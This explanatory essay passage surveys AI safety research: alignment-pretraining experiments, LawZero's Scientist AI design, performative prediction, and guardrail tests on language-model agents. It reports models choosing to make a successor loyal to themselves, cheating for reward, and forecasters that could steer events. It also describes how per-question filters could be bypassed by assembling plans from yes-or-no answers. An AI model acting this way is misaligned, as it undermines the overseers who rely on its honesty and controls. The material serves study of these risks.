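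In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. An AI in these documents faced a high-stakes choice and acted well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

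They then told each model that it was an AI and asked it thousands of questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The first column covers questions with matching synthetic documents, and the second covers questions without them.

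| Training text | Matching documents | No matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions the synthetic documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% might reflect confusion as much as bad character. The extra bad examples also made no difference on questions the documents didn't cover. Filtering reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI has some effect.

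Tice and colleagues next trained all four models as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model whose training included text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. The models were small and had no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now standard for leading models. The researchers also trained each version only once because of the cost.

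In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on some of the same documents, between the initial training on text and the training on reasoning. On the two-choice questions, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but the differences were smaller. On a varied set of chat tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as one trained on neither, or better. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

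OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect, so the weak result is more informative. It suggests that both kinds of document may draw attention to alignment and help the model learn good behaviour later, which would fit the surprising result from Tice and colleagues. However, OpenAI tested only one type of document, added late in training, and a larger amount might have had a more lasting effect.

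The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, doubts that such text has much influence on models in practice. It discusses an experiment in which extra documents made a model more likely to cheat for reward. The researchers added those documents through fine-tuning, a brief period of further training, which gives text more influence than it has when scattered through a huge collection. Every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, though training that taught only the format of answers left some of it in place.

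Later training can also override documents meant to improve a model's behaviour. When models learn to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning, they sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by first training a model on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, so that it would have no reason to take on a bad character when it cheated. The model spoke more favourably of cheating, but it still misbehaved in unrelated ways after learning to cheat. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable did prevent the problem.

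Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an old one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also reports mixed results in its survey of earlier work. In some experiments, the effects of documents about good conduct lasted through reinforcement learning, while in others the benefit weakened when the model was under active pressure to misbehave.

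These experiments make it likely that text about AI shapes how a model plays an AI before it has had much other training, and that the effect often fades with further training. They don't measure the probability a model assigns to a malign AI having written a brilliant piece of research. Hubinger and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by telling a model that somebody has produced a very advanced technology and comparing the probabilities it gives to human and AI inventors. Repeating the question with increasingly strange achievements would show whether those probabilities change as the floor argument predicts.

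## Scientist AI: a design that keeps forecasting apart from goals

A language model that continues a document has to predict what its author would write, so its answer could be what a malign author would say. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that treats documents as evidence about the world instead of continuing them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues called this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They hoped it would help human scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and make it safer to build more capable systems.

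*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from LawZero, says that agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight. LawZero aims to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals. In the overview's sense, a system has a goal if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its developers give one class double weight.

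### What someone said and what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. It divides the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proved statement. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the data would contain the true record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the Earth does so is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

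Here is how that might work for a town's press release announcing that road deaths fell by a fifth. Before reading it, the predictor gives the fall a probability of 20%. It also estimates that the town would issue the release 90% of the time if the fall were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' rule then gives

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

so the predictor should now consider the fall 69% likely. A language model prompted with the same release would probably carry on writing as though the fall had happened.

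The general target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what a prior becomes once all the evidence is in:

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, which favours simpler explanations, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers train a network, Q, to approximate it. For hard questions, a second network called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. Q estimates how likely each one is to be true and combines the results. The Explainer can generate misleading arguments, but it doesn't assess whether they are right.

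Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, its data and the limits of its computation, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

If all this worked, the owner of the vault could ask whether the diamond was there instead of what the camera would show. But the predictor would have to use the words "the diamond is in the vault" with the same meaning as the owner. Bengio and colleagues expect that meaning to become fixed because the same words appear in measurements, translations, contradictions and many people's claims. They accept that this only partly solves the problem of extracting what a model has learned. They also specify what sorting the records must achieve, but don't give a finished method for doing it.

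### Training that ignores what the answers do

Bengio and colleagues want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards or penalises a predictor for the effects of its answers. Training can penalise a predictor for forecasting a market crash poorly, but not for causing one with its forecast. The rule also means that developers cannot choose between saved versions of a network by how accurate their forecasts were after release, because a version may have done well by influencing events. Developers can still add those events to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

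Rewarding accuracy after release would be risky because a system can steer events without making a bad forecast. Bengio and colleagues show this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast for that step if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5, which would push the counter towards 5 and keep it nearby.

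Their formal version of consequence-invariance rules this out. If we swap futures that the prior treats as equally likely, and leave the past alone, the predictor's answers must swap in the same way. In the example, exchanging left and right gives

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

The steering predictor gives 75% at position 3, so the rule requires 25% at position −3, but the predictor gives 75% there too. But a predictor that steers towards zero passes, because it gives 25% at 3 and 75% at −3. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

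They apply the condition to the training process because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors anyway. They also admit that the condition is hard to test by looking at a system's answers.

### A surrounding program with the goals in it

A predictor like this doesn't act on its own. A surrounding program, the scaffold, selects its queries and controls how its answers are used. People write the scaffold's goals and rules as explicit criteria that others can audit, whereas a goal a network has learned may be impossible to find.

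The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm, H:

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, Δ is about 1.1. With α at 0.7, which allows the odds of harm to roughly double, the guardrail would withhold the answer.

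Because the test is relative, its effect depends on the starting risk. The same threshold would let through an answer that raised the chance of harm from 10% to 18%. The test also relies on silence being the safe choice, which it may not be when a doctor is waiting for a diagnosis.

### What the safety bound says

Training could still produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the way needed to let a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. They prove that, at every step of training,

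P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof groups possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. C_bad is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share by favouring dangerous predictors over others in the same band. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R_shell times C_bad.

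If in each band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This limit holds within each band, so it also holds for the average over all bands. The mathematics is easy if we assume that C_bad exists, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small.

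Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes each of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A predictor that generally underrates psychological harm would get all 10,000 messages wrong for the same reason. If one in a million predictors in some band had that tendency, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required.

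The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training never uses the effects of answers, it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Researchers can't compute either number in practice, but they could train many networks and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

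The wider safety case needs some further assumptions:

- The guardrail must be good enough when it uses the honest posterior itself. Many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 5%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 130-fold.
- The prior and the data must be neutral, so nobody can have chosen them to steer events.
- The data must contain enough information to recognise the harm. The theorem measures danger by the honest posterior's estimate, which may differ from the real risk.

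The bound doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't cover the safety of any agent built on the predictor, which is a large omission because two of the uses LawZero has in mind involve agents or building more capable AI.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an honest forecast can change what happens once people read it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that investors trust, whose prediction of a share price will move the price. There can then be several forecasts that would each come true if published.

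Suppose a model predicts a struggling company's chance of going bankrupt. If it predicts 10%, most investors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it predicts 99%, they sell, lenders withdraw and the chance becomes 99%. A correct forecast of probability p has an average squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training that rewarded accuracy after publication would therefore favour the 99% forecast, even though publishing it makes bankruptcy almost certain.

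Juan Perdomo and co-authors called this kind of problem performative prediction in a 2020 paper. They distinguished a stable forecast, which is still the best one for the world that results from publishing it, from the forecast with the lowest error after its own publication. Both forecasts for the company are stable, but only the alarming one also has the lowest error.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the machine hides its answer from everyone until the event is over, and training scores only those hidden answers. An answer that nobody reads can't influence the event, so manipulating readers can't improve the score. The machine does best by always predicting what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly suggested asking for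 predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect.

The drawback is that people want to use the answers. If a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam when no warning goes out, a counterfactual oracle will forecast 90%. Drivers who read the forecast then avoid the road, so it stays clear.

The 2026 design deals with this by asking the predictor about its own influence. The predictor treats each published forecast as an intervention, in Pearl's sense, and estimates what would happen if the scaffold released a particular number q. The scaffold then looks for a number that satisfies

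q = Q(event | do(release q))

For the company, forecasts of 10% and 99% both satisfy it. For the road, there may be no forecast that does. If a jam is 90% likely after any forecast below 50%, and 10% likely after any other forecast, every forecast will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points. The scaffold can then release a forecast that minimizes this error, or release nothing.

When several numbers work, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by explicit rules, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. The table shows which forecasts different rules would choose for the company and for a second company, with "commits least" interpreted as closest to 50%.

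| Forecasts of bankruptcy that would come true | Lowest error | Commits least | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% or 60% | 1% | 60% | 1% |

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome even if the rule for choosing the forecast ignores consequences. For the second company, the neutral-looking rule leads to a 60% chance of ruin instead of a 1% chance. Both forecasts are honest, so whoever publishes one is also choosing between two futures. The advantage of the 2026 design is that people can see and debate the rule, whereas a network trained on its own published forecasts might learn one that nobody knew about. But the design requires good estimates of what would happen after forecasts that the system never releases, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

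Forecasting can therefore do harm by changing events, as well as through the malign authors discussed earlier. But both dangers can arise even if the forecaster has no preference between futures, which is what the training rule is meant to ensure.

### From judging chess moves to playing them

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. For example, an AI could be trained only to classify chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its top-rated move every turn, the unchanged classifier has become a chess player.

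Another participant replied that the training still matters, because an AI is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards outcomes, measures them over long periods, and links it closely to the world. The participant placed a system trained for years on a company's share price at one extreme and a system trained only on its immediate outputs at the other. They agreed that LawZero's proposals make agency less likely, but doubted that the proposals would still work at superhuman levels of ability.

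Both points seem right, because they concern different things. If the owner of the chess classifier always plays the lowest-rated move, the owner will lose every game, but the classifier will keep rating moves as before. A system with the goal of winning would have a reason to change its ratings. So the classifier has no hidden plan to win. But a person who always plays its highest-rated move has still built a chess player that is just as hard to beat as if the classifier had such a plan.

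The same thing happens when a program forecasts the results of many actions and carries out the one with the best forecast. As with the robots, choosing the highest forecast also tends to pick out the model's mistakes. This weakens the argument behind the safety bound. Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor's mistakes to be scattered, so that they rarely combine into a harmful plan, but a search through possible plans can find the cases where they do.

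Suppose one plan in a million is harmful, but a perfectly honest predictor mistakenly gives it a low harm estimate and the highest forecast of success. A person who compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a plan. A program that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version may need just two restrictions. Users could ask only factual questions, and couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A second copy of the predictor would block questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

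Those restrictions would stop a direct request for a plan, but a user could still assemble one from factual questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of a million. A filter that checked each question separately might not detect this.

### Guardrails tested on working agents

Nobody has yet tested a full Scientist AI as a guardrail, but researchers have tested ordinary language models in that role. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models tasks in two test environments, one with office-style digital work and one with simulated household chores. Each model worked under three conditions: with no forecasts, with a forecaster it could consult but whose advice it could ignore, and with a guardrail that checked its proposed actions and sent back any that looked unsafe. In the main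 tests, the same model chose the actions and made the forecasts.

The table compares results without forecasts and with the guardrail. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100 for digital work, where safety means respecting limits on tools, files and information. The last column is the percentage of household attempts that finished the task and were confirmed safe.

| Model | Digital safety | Digital task completion | Safe household success |
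|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The guardrail made all four models safer at digital work, but three of them had fewer safe successes in the household tasks. It also required processing about six times as much text on digital tasks and three times as much on household ones. Optional advice was less effective. It lowered the digital safety scores of two models and raised those of the other two by under three points. Models consulted the forecaster in only 25% to 47% of digital tasks. When they did, they usually changed their action, but safety improved in at most a fifth of the cases scored.

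Poor forecasts were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded tasks and found that some had good overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, which were rarer than the safe ones. Several were much worse at spotting risks beyond the next action than at spotting risks in the next action itself.

They then changed the forecasts given to Qwen's guardrail. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is poor evidence that a guardrail correctly identifies danger.

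In another test, the guardrail ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and used the actual result instead of the model's own forecast. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with forecasts. Knowing each action's immediate result didn't prevent later violations. This is a practical example of the gap in LawZero's safety case, where individually acceptable steps can lead to harm over time.

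These guardrails used ordinary language models without LawZero's training, so the results provide little evidence about whether its predictor would be honest. But they suggest that an honest predictor would need to forecast more than one step ahead, and that developers would have to test the whole system, not just its forecasts.

### One question asked three ways

A city council wants to cut the city's carbon emissions by 30% in ten years. It could ask a predictive model about this in any of the ways shown here.

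| | Forecast | Action-conditioned forecast | Request for a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the city meet its target? | Will it meet the target if it charges cars to enter the centre? | The city met its target. What did it do? |
| Who selects the action | The council, without suggestions | The council, or a program that compares the answers | The model proposes one, and the council accepts or rejects it |
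| What the selection favours | Whatever the council values | The highest forecast, if that is the rule | Paths that are both likely and successful |
| What a person can check | The result, and the model's record on similar questions | The result of the chosen action, but not of the others | Each proposed step, and a separate forecast for the whole path |

A forecast of 15% doesn't commit the council to any action, though publishing it might discourage people from trying. If the council asks about particular measures, it chooses the list and can leave out anything it would be ashamed to do. It can learn whether the forecasts for the rejected measures were right only if other cities try them.

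A request for a path to the target can produce measures that nobody on the council would have listed. One such measure is to make a steelworks move out of the city, which lowers the city's emissions and leaves the world's unchanged. The council can read the proposal and object, but a single generated path doesn't come with a probability of success, or a list of the alternatives and why they were less likely.

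There is a good case that asking for a path to a target differs in kind from asking for a forecast. The right answer to "Will the city meet its target?" doesn't depend on what the person asking hopes for, whereas the target determines which paths count as answers. A forecast can also turn out well or badly calibrated, but a proposed path is not a claim about what will happen. And when the request is for a path, the model generates the options instead of the council.

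The difference is arguably one of degree, because anyone with a forecaster can produce the same paths. A short program draws a plan from the base distribution, uses the forecaster to estimate its probability of success, and accepts the plan with that probability. If it rejects the plan, it draws another. As with filtered training, the accepted plans have the same distribution as answers from a model conditioned on success. With an overall success rate of 15%, the program needs about seven draws on average. A user could even ask Scientist AI for such a plan directly, because questions to it can include future events as conditions.

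Selection can also be stronger when the council asks only for forecasts. Conditioning on an outcome with a probability of 15% makes any harmful plan at most 6.7 times as likely as before. Choosing the best of N plans from the same base distribution can make a harmful plan up to N times as likely. A program that compares a million forecasts could therefore be far more dangerous than a request for a path to a fairly ordinary result, but a request for a one-in-a-billion result could be worse than either.

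The argument from degree is a better guide to how much harm to expect. The difference in kind matters more for oversight, because a council that writes its own list knows what it is considering. Even if the predictor were honest, an auditor of a system built on Scientist AI would still need to find out who supplied the options, how many the program compared, and how unlikely any imposed outcome was.
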